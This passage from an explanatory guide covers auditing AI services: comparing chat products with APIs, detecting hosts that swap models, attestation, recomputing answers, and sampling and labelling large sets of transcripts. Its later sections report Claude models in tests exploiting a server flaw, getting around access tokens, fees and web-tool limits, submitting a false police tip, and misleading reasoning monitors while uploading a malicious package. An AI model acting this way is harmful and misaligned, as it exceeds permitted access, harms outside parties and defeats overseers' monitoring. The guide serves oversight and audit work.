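Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chat products, but could not fully do so with the controls that companies offer. They first added system prompts found circulating online, which may have been incomplete or out of date. With these prompts, repeated API answers agreed with each other 95.4% of the time, down from 97.2% and close to the chat products' 94.8%. The average accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, hardly changed, going from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of each word,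 made no significant difference in any of eight trials. Changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one of eight. These trials covered only four models and two benchmarks, so the settings could matter more elsewhere.

### Sources, web search and long conversations

The two routes differ even more in the websites they cite. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 product questions from real chatbot conversations and put each one three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites without logging in. A fraction of a second after capturing each answer, their software sent the same question to the corresponding API. They measured overlap as the number of websites that both answers cite divided by the number that either cites. Overlap averaged 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. In 60.9% of the ChatGPT pairs, the answers had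 no website in common.

Two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared only 26.0% of their websites, so much of the disagreement in these figures is ordinary variation. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Challenges of Auditing* when they put 50 patients' health questions to GPT-5.4.

| Average share of websites in common | Chat and API | Two chat answers | Two API answers |
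|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, products (Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues) | 12.0% | 26.0% | 37.9% |
| Gemini, products (Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues) | 14.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% |
| ChatGPT, health (Pu and colleagues) | 29.8% | about 39% | about 39% |

In every row, the two routes agree less with each other than either does with itself, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference. Some of the difference is systematic. In the product audit, Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than the Gemini website to include YouTube among its sources, and 29 points more likely to include Reddit. A researcher who used the API to study how much Gemini's shopping advice relies on Reddit would have greatly overstated that reliance.

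The product audit also shows that a single answer is a small sample of what ChatGPT cites and recommends. ChatGPT cited an average of 2.65 websites per question when asked once, and 5.56 different websites when asked three times. Two answers to the same question shared only about 18% of their recommended products. That figure is a lower bound because the audit counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

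Web search can change whether the API or the chat product scores higher. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (August 2026) compares 4,812 answers that GPT-5.3 Instant gave to 401 questions through the API and the chat product, with search on and off. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions, the API scored 88.5% and the chat product 85.9% without search. With search, the API scored 80.6% and the chat product 84.4%. The two also shared only 4% of their cited pages and 7% of their cited websites over three runs each.

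The August study and Wang and colleagues got opposite results for GPT-5.3 Instant on BBQ without search, although both used the same API name for the model. Wang and colleagues found the chat product 2.5 points better than the API, while the August study found it 2.8 points worse, a difference that chance might explain. One team used business accounts and the other stayed logged out, and they drew different samples of questions. The gap between the chat product and the API may not have a single value, even for one model and one benchmark.

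Responses from the API and the chat app can differ more in longer conversations than on test questions. The April 2026 study *LLM Spirals of Delusion* used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with delusions or conspiracy theories. Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded every reply. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed somewhat more in ChatGPT. An audit through the API would therefore have overstated the harmful behaviour of GPT-4o in ChatGPT and understated that of GPT-5. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations and the two graders agreed only moderately.

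The API also changed over time. In an August 2025 test through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October, the model under the same API name showed roughly the opposite ratio. OpenAI's documentation had presented that version as a way to evaluate the model behind ChatGPT.

### Why the cause remains unknown

To isolate a cause, a researcher has to change one thing and keep everything else the same. A chat product and the API can differ in model version, system prompt, search tool, safety filters and server software all at once, and outsiders can hold only some of these fixed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not confirm which model they were testing. The ChatGPT page did not show the model's name, so they relied on the chatbot's statement that it was GPT-5.6 Luna, which is weak evidence, and chose the API model to match. In *LLM Spirals of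 Delusion*, the API requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, so they also passed through another company's servers.

The gap between ChatGPT and API answers changes with the model, so an auditor can't measure it once and correct for it afterwards. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.3's answers were easier to read in ChatGPT than through the API, whereas GPT-5.4's were harder. With GPT-5.3, 98% of ChatGPT answers invited the user to continue the conversation, compared with 71% of API answers. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 67% and 99%. The medical content differed much less. Two GPT-5.3 answers from the same source shared about 65% of the clinical concepts they added, compared with about 62% when one came from ChatGPT and the other from the API. An API test may therefore be a better guide to which illnesses a chatbot mentions than to how it talks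 to the user.

The company could find the cause by rerunning a few thousand messages through its product and changing one component at a time, for example by removing only the output filter. An auditor with access should ask the company to do this. An auditor without access should test the product itself if the claim is about the product, and should repeat every question to learn how much answers to the same question vary.

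### Comparing two sets of answers

Sometimes the claim is about the API itself. For example, the support assistant's operator may pay another company to host care-3 but be unable to see which model the host runs. If the operator has a trusted copy of care-3, it can compare the host's answers with that copy's.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test that many later researchers have used as a starting point. Models choose words partly by chance, so one answer proves little, and the test compares two sets. In a typical run, the auditor takes these steps:

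1. Pick 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. Collect an average of 10 answers per prompt from the API and 10 from the trusted copy, or 250 on each side.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word).
4. Combine the averages into one number, the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart the two sets are.

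The formula is:

distance = (average match within the trusted set) + (average match within the API set) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two API answers at 14, and one answer from each set at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the same model had produced both sets, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To judge whether 8 is large, the auditor can pool all the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of these random distances reach 8, the difference between the original sets is unlikely to be due to chance.

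The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference. In simulations, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against watermarked or quantised models. Quantising a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes less computation to run. When they substituted a different model, the test almost always detected the change, except between closely related models such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B (76% power).

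In the summer of 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models for their paper "Model Equality Testing". Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failed test doesn't show that a company cheated, since quantisation, a watermark or a software bug can also change the answers. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The researchers published their code, so anyone can rerun the method.

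### What can defeat the test

Small changes are the hardest to detect. Gao and colleagues found their test much weaker when the only change was from full to half precision. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that for smaller models the test's power against quantisation stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than chance if the test also wrongly flags 5% of honest services. An honest host can also fail the test, because the same study found large distances between copies of one model, even at a reputable provider. It attributes them to differences in server software.

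A host can also hide a switch deliberately. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that differences between models of one family can be subtle, and that a provider can obscure them with a prompt or by editing the answers. A provider can even train a weaker model to imitate the answers that auditors look for, according to work cited by Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*

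Researchers also disagree about what counts as the same model. Gao and colleagues consider a model changed if the host quantises it without saying so. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test that also uses only the text of the answers, but it counts some forms of quantisation among a host's legitimate choices. A host could therefore fail the first test and pass the second even if both tests worked correctly. As in the COMPAS dispute, the auditor has to choose the criterion before testing. For care-3, the obvious place to look for a criterion is the operator's contract with the host.

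### Resellers

The strongest evidence that some sellers swap models concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. It found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers.

Eleven of 24 models from three popular resellers failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to specially chosen questions. Three more deviated substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Ordinary differences in server software seem unlikely to explain a drop that large.

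Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match with another model supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it. They don't extend their results to the other 14 services, and the findings don't cover official APIs. Individuals with no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished, so an auditor trying to follow up the findings may have nobody to send a preservation request to.

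### The 59-request calculation

A host that swaps every answer takes a large risk of discovery. It could save some money at less risk by sending only a small share of requests to a cheaper model. Suppose that share is 5%, the host picks requests at random, and the auditor can recognise every answer from the other model. Each request then has a 95% chance of showing nothing. The chance that *n* requests in a row show nothing is 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59:

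0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.048

So 59 requests give the auditor a 95% chance of seeing at least one switch. Rarer switches take more requests. In the support assistant's log, 0.4% of flagged messages went to the wrong model. At that rate, an outsider would need 748 test messages for the same chance of catching one.

Real tests need many more requests because auditors can seldom tell with certainty that an answer came from the other model. If they can recognise only one in five of that model's answers, only 1% of all requests reveal the switch, and the number of requests needed rises from 59 to 299.

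False alarms further increase the number of requests needed. Suppose that 1% of honest answers look as though another model wrote them. An honest host would then produce about three suspicious answers in 299 requests, so finding one doesn't show that the host switched models. The auditor has to show that the rate of suspicious answers is higher than 1%. If the host switches models on 5% of requests and 20% of the switched answers look suspicious, the rate would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. The auditor needs about 1,800 requests to distinguish 1.95% from 1% with a 95% chance of detection and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

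An auditor can also use the rate of suspicious answers to estimate what share of requests the host diverts. Zhang, Zhang and Qin subtract the honest rate from the observed rate, then divide by the other model's rate minus the honest rate. Here that gives (1.95 − 1) ÷ (20 − 1) = 5%.

The IRIS test asks a model for random digits or coin flips. Models are bad at producing random answers, and their biases differ from model to model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the same weakness to identify a model from answers only one token long. On pairs of commercial models that differed enough, IRIS detected the diversion of 30% of requests to another model 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because their quantisation and software differed. A host might also notice a stream of requests for random digits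 and send all of them to the genuine model.

A host that diverts 5% of its traffic may do so only at busy hours, for long messages or for certain customers, rather than at random. An auditor who sends 1,800 short questions on a Sunday night could miss the diversion entirely.

### A newer test on ordinary questions

Mei and colleagues use ordinary questions, which are harder for a host to recognise as a test. The auditor runs the claimed model on a separate computer and calculates how improbable each word of the host's answer is under that model. The score for an answer is:

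z = (actual improbability − expected improbability) ÷ standard deviation

An honest host may use settings that make all its answers a little more or less predictable. The method therefore adjusts one setting, the temperature, until the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. An answer from another model tends to stand out even after this adjustment. The auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and compares the count with a limit found by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 sets of honest settings. In the main tests, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

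For answers of at most 30 tokens, the table gives the chance of detecting a host that claims to serve the model Qwen3.8-27B but sends some requests elsewhere.

| Model that replaces it | Share of requests | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 5% | 52% | 76% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 5% | 6% | 9% | 17% |
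| Qwen3.6-27B | 10% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% |

If the host sends 5% of requests to the previous release, 400 requests give a 17% chance of detection, far below the 95% predicted for 59 requests. Testing longer answers improved detection in most cases, but when the previous release came from its developer's own platform, that test caught it at most 7% of the time.

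Mei and colleagues tested 26 ordinary honest services, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. These low rates depended on a good list of honest settings. If the list had left out settings that discourage repetition, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service 26.9% of the time. The test also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

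Under the same conditions, the test by Gao and colleagues never detected a 10% diversion with 200 requests. The developers of a rival test made this comparison, and they had to adapt the older test to do so. They also simulated the dishonest hosts by mixing answers from two models, so a real host might be easier or harder to catch.

The method requires a copy of the claimed model, which rules it out for ChatGPT and Claude. An outsider can check a reseller's GPT-5 against OpenAI's API but has no independent copy to check that API against. Comparing this month's answers with last month's can show that something changed, but not what. Comparing a chat product with the API is even less useful, because their answers can differ even when both use the same model. An auditor needs OpenAI's help to learn which model ChatGPT is using.

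### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation uses a computer chip to certify which software is running on it. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret key that the company operating the computer is not supposed to be able to read. When the model starts, the chip computes a hash of the software and the model file. The auditor sends a random number, and the chip uses the key to sign both the number and the hash, so the company can't reuse an old reply. The auditor then checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the hash with the expected one.

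Anyone can compute the expected hash of an open model from its published file. For a closed model, an independent tester could examine the model once, in a secure room, and record its hash. Attestation could later show that the company's servers run the model the tester examined, without revealing the model to anyone else.

Some researchers prefer attestation because it avoids the statistical problems of comparing answers. According to Zhang, Zhang and Qin, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* treats diversions of a small share of requests as a reason to fall back on trusted hardware. But the servers need suitable chips and may run somewhat slower, because they have to encrypt data that enters or leaves the protected area. Every software update changes the hash, so someone has to inspect and approve each new version. The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer. The audited company has physical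 access to its own servers, and researchers with physical access to protected chips have extracted secrets from several designs.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

Recomputation requires good records but no special chips. For each answer, the company stores the full input, the settings, the model identifier and the output. It gives an outside witness a hash of these records every hour or day. The auditor picks a random sample only after the witness has received the hash, then reruns it with the named model on a computer that the company doesn't control, or at least can't tamper with unnoticed.

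The rerun rarely reproduces every answer word for word. Different chips and server programs round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. The auditor can avoid this by checking whether the model would plausibly have chosen each word of the recorded answer, given the recorded words before it. If the company also stored the random numbers used to choose the words, the auditor should expect nearly every word to match.

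This makes switches much easier to recognise than they are from outside, so the 59-request calculation becomes more realistic. If another model wrote 5% of the stored answers and the check detects nearly all of them, a sample of 60 or 70 answers should be enough to reveal the switching. The auditor also doesn't have to invent realistic test messages, because the sample consists of real ones.

Checking answers from a model of moderate size costs little. Mei and colleagues run a similar calculation on models with about 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). One AI chip takes about eight minutes to process 200 answers of up to 400 tokens, or 2.4 seconds per answer. If care-3 were of similar size, one chip could check all 10,000 of the month's flagged messages in under seven hours, for about $20 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The largest models need many chips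 at once and would cost far more to check, but checking 1% of their answers should add no more than about 1% to the computing bill, because checking a finished answer takes less time than writing it.

A cryptographic proof could in principle replace both the special chip and the rerun. The company would attach a proof to each answer showing that the named model produced it. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model. That figure is now old, but it shows why researchers looked for faster methods.

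### From what ran to what the user received

Attestation and recomputation can both succeed while users receive something else. The support assistant's message at 02:14 illustrates several ways this could happen:

- **Another server answers.** The host attests one server that runs care-3 and sends some requests to others that run a cheaper model. To prevent this, the attested server has to sign every answer with a key that exists only inside it.
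- **The input changes on the way.** The named model answers, but under a system prompt that tells it to keep replies short and leave out helplines. The signature has to cover everything the model read as well as what it wrote.
- **A filter changes the answer afterwards.** If care-3 had answered that night, its signature would cover a reply with a helpline number, and the customer would still have seen the number masked.
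- **The stored answer never reached anyone.** The operator shows the customer general-7's answer, has care-3 write another for the log, and stores only that one. Recomputation would confirm that care-3 wrote the stored answer.

The last case is the hardest to find from the company's side because its stored records all agree with each other. The auditor needs a copy of what the customer saw, from a browser capture, an account export or a planted message. Each difference between that copy and the model's output must then match a company record of filtering. For the reply at 02:14, that record would be the output filter's entry.

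## Sampling and reading large sets of traces

An auditor can check a single reply, such as the one at 02:14, against every record it left. But the support assistant's log for the month holds 1,994,000 messages, and at 30 seconds each, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to read them. Auditors therefore read some of the records, or have software read them, and infer the rest. Their inferences depend on how they chose the records and how often the person or software reading them makes mistakes.

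### Defining the population

The population is the full set of records that a conclusion covers. If an auditor wants to test whether flagged messages reached the safety-tuned model, the population is the 10,000 messages that the operator's classifier flagged for self-harm. If the auditor wants to find out how many messages from people at risk the classifier missed, the population is the 1,984,000 logged messages that it didn't flag. Another 6,000 messages are missing from the log, so no sample of the log can represent them.

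The auditor also has to decide what counts as one record. If a customer in distress sends ten messages in one conversation and the classifier flags only the fourth, that could be nine misses when counting messages but none when counting conversations. Messages that the app resent after a timeout should probably count once, and the auditor's own planted messages shouldn't count at all. The auditor should then freeze the list of records before drawing the random numbers that pick from it, so that nobody at the company can know which records the auditor will read.

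A review can miss cases when the list is incomplete, as happened when Anthropic searched its own tests for security incidents. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had done so, according to Fortune (2026). In September Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had carried out the search and had missed a set of transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did in a session. Staff had found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, which they could not have found by reading the original 141,006 runs more carefully.

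### Random, stratified and targeted samples

| Sample | How the auditor picks records | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every record has the same chance | A rate for the whole population, with a margin of error |
| Stratified | At random within groups, such as languages | A rate for each group, and for the whole population after weighting |
| Targeted | By keyword, complaint or suspicious score | Examples and a minimum count, but no rate |

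A stratified sample is useful when a small group matters. If 400 of the 10,000 flagged messages are in Spanish, a random sample of 500 would include only about 20 of them. An auditor who instead reads 250 in Spanish and 250 in other languages learns much more about how the system treats Spanish speakers. To estimate a rate for all flagged messages, the auditor must then weight each group by its true share, which is 4% for Spanish rather than its 50% share of the sample.

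A targeted sample is the quickest way to find failures. Suppose the auditor searches the unflagged messages for "don't want to live" and gets 300 results, of which 90 come from people at risk. The classifier therefore missed at least 90 messages, and reading them may show why. But the 30% rate applies only to messages with that phrase, and people in despair often use other words.

Random samples can also mislead if the records come in clusters. An auditor who picks 300 conversations and reads ten messages in each has read 3,000 messages, but messages in the same conversation tend to be similar. In the worst case, the messages within each conversation are all alike, and the sample gives only as much information as 300 independent messages.

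### Estimating what the flag missed

An auditor who read all 10,000 flagged messages would learn how many were false alarms but nothing about what the classifier missed. Every miss is among the 1,984,000 unflagged messages, so the auditor has to read some of those.

Suppose the auditor reads a random 3,000, which takes about 25 hours, and finds no misses. If the true rate of misses were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be:

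0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.05

With 95% confidence, the rate is at most about 0.1%, which still allows 1,984 missed messages. A shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of records read to get the upper limit when a random sample contains no cases.

If every flagged message is a true case, the classifier may therefore catch as few as 10,000 of 11,984 true cases, or 83%. If a fifth of the flags are false alarms, the figure falls to 80%. An operator could truthfully report finding no misses in a review of 3,000 unflagged messages even if its classifier missed one case in six.

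In the invented example, the classifier missed 2,000 messages, so a random sample of 3,000 messages would contain three of them on average. The table shows what an auditor could conclude from different results.

| Unflagged messages read | Misses found | Plausible total of misses | Share of cases the flag catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 to 1,984 | 83% to 100% |
| 3,000 | 3 | About 400 to 5,800 | 63% to 96% |
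| 30,000 | 30 | About 1,300 to 2,800 | 78% to 88% |

Finding three misses in the sample gives a range of about 400 to 5,800 for the true total. If the true total were below about 400, a sample of this size would contain three or more misses less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above about 5,800, the sample would contain three or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. Reading ten times as many messages narrows the range considerably but takes 250 hours.

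An auditor can use the classifier's scores to read more efficiently, by sampling a larger share of the unflagged messages that scored higher. Suppose the classifier flags messages that score 0.80 or more, and that 40,000 unflagged messages scored between 0.40 and 0.80 while the other 1,944,000 scored lower. The auditor reads 1,500 from each group and finds 60 misses in the higher group and none in the lower. The higher group then has an estimated miss rate of 4%, or about 1,600 messages, with a range of roughly 1,200 to 2,000. An auditor who ignored the group sizes and applied the sample's overall miss rate of 2% to all 1,984,000 messages would estimate 39,680 misses instead of about 1,600.

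This design raises the lower limit for the total from about 400 to about 1,200. It does little to lower the upper limit, because finding no misses among 1,500 low-scoring messages is still consistent with a miss rate of 0.2%, or almost 3,900 missed messages. The stratified sample is better for finding out whether the classifier misses many people, but showing that it misses very few requires reading a lot of low-scoring messages.

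### Correcting an automated labeller's count

A language model can read all 1,984,000 unflagged messages, but its false positives can easily outnumber the real cases. Suppose it identifies 90% of the 2,000 messages from people at risk (1,800) and wrongly labels 0.5% of the other 1,982,000 as at-risk (9,910). It would report 11,710 cases, almost six times the true number.

An auditor who knows both error rates can correct the count:

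true cases = (cases reported − false positive rate × messages read) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

(11,710 − 0.005 × 1,984,000) ÷ (0.90 − 0.005) = 1,790 ÷ 0.895 = 2,000

The correction works here only because the example supplies the exact error rates. The answer would be about 4,200 if the false positive rate were 0.4%, and about five if it were 0.59%. To measure a rate of 0.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label around 19,000 harmless messages by hand.

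The formula is much more reliable for common events. Suppose the labeller checks the answers to the 10,000 flagged messages and marks 9,000 as containing a helpline number. With a detection rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 5%, the corrected count is 9,140. Doubling the false positive rate to 10% lowers it only to about 9,090.

For rare events, it is usually better to have people check a random sample of the cases the labeller flagged, which doesn't require knowing the false positive rate. If they read 1,000 of the 11,710 flagged cases and confirm 154, then about 1,800 of the flagged cases are real, with a range of roughly 1,540 to 2,070.

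The estimate still leaves out the cases the labeller missed, which are scattered among almost two million other messages. The auditor can read a random sample of those messages, or test the labeller on cases found another way, such as messages that support staff had passed to a manager. If the labeller recognises 90 out of 100 such cases, the estimate becomes 1,800 ÷ 0.9 = 2,000. But staff probably noticed the more explicit messages, so the labeller's true detection rate may be lower and the true total higher.

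### People and language models as readers

People are good at judging context, and a trained reader can usually tell that "this delay is killing me" is a complaint about a refund. But they are slow, get tired, and disagree with each other, and each additional reader is another person who sees customers' private messages. More records and more time don't always help. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with extensive records of research projects did little better than chance at spotting deliberate faults (*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*).

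A language model can read far more if it has a rubric, written instructions that define each label and explain what to do in borderline cases. Anthropic had another AI model review about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and false reports that a task was complete. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor on all but one. Such comparisons can be reliable despite a fair number of labelling errors if the errors affect both models equally. They would be unreliable if the newer model had become better at misleading the reviewing model. Because the sessions were simulated, the results don't show how often any of these behaviours occurs in real use.

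In large reviews, people often read only a tiny part of the transcripts a model screens. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such review. A setting meant for internal use had stopped the filters from blocking dangerous requests and logging what they flagged, so the company had to review the raw transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 picked out 1,197 transcripts. Staff read 62, plus 30 chosen at random from red-teaming work, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Even if all 30 were harmless, the rule of three implies that up to about 10% of the red-teaming transcripts could have been harmful.

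A model reader can also be misled by the explanations in the transcript. In one of the four incidents in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was possible. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them only the output of each tool call, without what came before. An auditor could similarly have the labeller judge the actions and results before it sees the agent's account of them.

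### Formal rules over sequences of events

Some claims are about the order of events, for example that the assistant never pays a refund before a manager approves it. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC, a family of algorithms for checking such claims. A labeller, which can be a language model, records simple facts at each step, such as "manager approved" or "refund paid". A program then checks the sequence of facts against a rule written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

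After every step, the program rewrites the rule to state what the rest of the log must satisfy. If no later steps could satisfy the rewritten rule, the program reports a violation and lists the steps that led to it, which an auditor can check by hand. Alamdari and colleagues prove that such a report is correct if the labels are correct.

A rule that requires an event should specify when it must happen by. Suppose an auditor writes that whenever the classifier flags a message, the customer must eventually see a helpline number. The classifier flags a message at 02:14, but the number is masked in the answer, so the rule is not yet satisfied. A member of staff sends the number at 08:40, which satisfies the rule after more than six hours. If nobody had ever sent it, the program still wouldn't have reported a violation, because the number could always have come later. A better rule would require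 the number to appear before the conversation closes.

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language models that judged whole logs on their own. The logs came from AI agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and did school science experiments in simulated environments, and sometimes broke their rules. The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines the share of real violations found with the share of reported violations that were real. TRAC consistently scored highest. Even with a small model as its labeller, it beat the largest models working alone, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges the correct facts for every step did not reliably improve their scores, so their main difficulty was probably following the sequence of events.

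A second experiment supports that explanation. The researchers asked models whether one event was eventually followed by another, and varied the distance between them from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a distance of about ten steps, and their answers became nearly random. The best models handled this simple rule but got worse with distance when the rule was more complex. Accuracy also fell as models had to check more rules at once, from 1 up to 20.

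The comparison somewhat favours TRAC. The correct answers came from running TRAC itself with perfect labels. TRAC also used formal rules, while the judges had descriptions in ordinary language, so any ambiguity in the wording counted against the judges. The simulated environments made the facts easy to label, since "package delivered" is much clearer than "customer at risk". Stronger models than Gemini 2.5 Pro have also come out since. Still, it seems sensible in an audit to have a person or model decide what happened in each message and a program check the order.

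Rules also can't catch a type of failure that nobody thought to describe, so an auditor who wants to discover new problems has to read some transcripts without a fixed list of failures to look for.

### Tools, and checking labels against people

Several tools help with this kind of exploration. Docent, from the AI oversight lab Transluce, summarises and groups agents' transcripts and lets users search them with plain-language questions. Inspect Scout works with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and can run language-model readers and simple text searches over a collection of transcripts. Anthropic's Clio groups conversations by topic and leaves out private details, so staff can see broad patterns without opening individual chats. These tools make it easier to find cases, but a count from any of them has the same kinds of labelling errors as the count of 11,710 and needs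 the same checks.

To check a model's labels, the auditor compares them with labels from people who have not seen the model's. At least two people should label each message independently, using the same rubric as the model, and discuss their disagreements afterwards. If they disagree often, the rubric is probably unclear, and their labels are not a firm standard for judging the model. The auditor should also set aside some messages for testing that nobody uses while writing the rubric. Otherwise the rubric may fit the test messages well and work badly on new ones.

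Simple agreement is a misleading measure when cases are rare. Suppose two people read 1,000 messages and each labels ten as coming from someone at risk, but only five of these are the same messages. They agree on 990 messages, or 99%, although they dispute half of each other's cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

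Here chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An auditor should also report the labeller's detection rate and false positive rate, since the corrected count depends on them.

The test set also needs enough real cases. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would contain about one person at risk, too few to measure a detection rate. The auditor can add messages that the labeller or a search picked out, as long as the calculation weights each group correctly.

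### Anthropic's review of past transcripts

After finding the fourth security incident, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four were also already known, which may have made them easier to find than unknown ones. To learn what the first scan missed, someone would need to read a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts it set aside.

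Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports less severe cases. According to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), most came from a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later added other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it was allowed to. The company searched these first for incidents as severe as the earlier ones, then for milder cases.

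The review found four types of action. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around access token or fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. In one case, it queried a state agency's database without paying. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

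Anthropic says that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. Rijo points out that the company's report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. Without those figures, readers can't calculate how often these actions happen, but the report is still good evidence that they happened, particularly because a company has little reason to invent such cases about its own product. The review was also unfinished in October, with a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts still to scan.

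The best-known case is a false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model had been told to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and it reached a page about an unsolved murder. On 18 July it filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September. It told the police on 7 October by their account, or 8 October by its own report. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

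Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing of the incident until Anthropic contacted them, then found the submission among the website's tips, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Their record confirms the event from outside Anthropic, but the police were unlikely to have discovered the tip before Anthropic did.

The order of the review probably explains much of the delay. Anthropic reasonably started with the most dangerous tests, but the tip came from an ordinary one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an August post, describes automated monitors that searched recent test transcripts for escapes from the testing environment and for faults in its setup. These monitors were unlikely to flag a model that sent a form during a run with permitted web access, because that is neither an escape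 nor a setup fault.

A check against Claude's instructions might also have missed the tip. According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not from sending forms. A random sample would probably have missed a single form among so many transcripts. A list of every form Claude had sent to an outside website would have included the tip, even if nobody had thought to look for messages to the police.

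Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It says its new tooling blocked all the described cases in tests. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so a stronger test would use incidents that people find by reading other transcripts without help from the tooling.

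## Explaining disagreements between the screen and the records

An auditor who reads enough traces will find some that don't match what a user saw. Often both the trace and the screen are accurate, but they show different moments or different attempts at the same answer.

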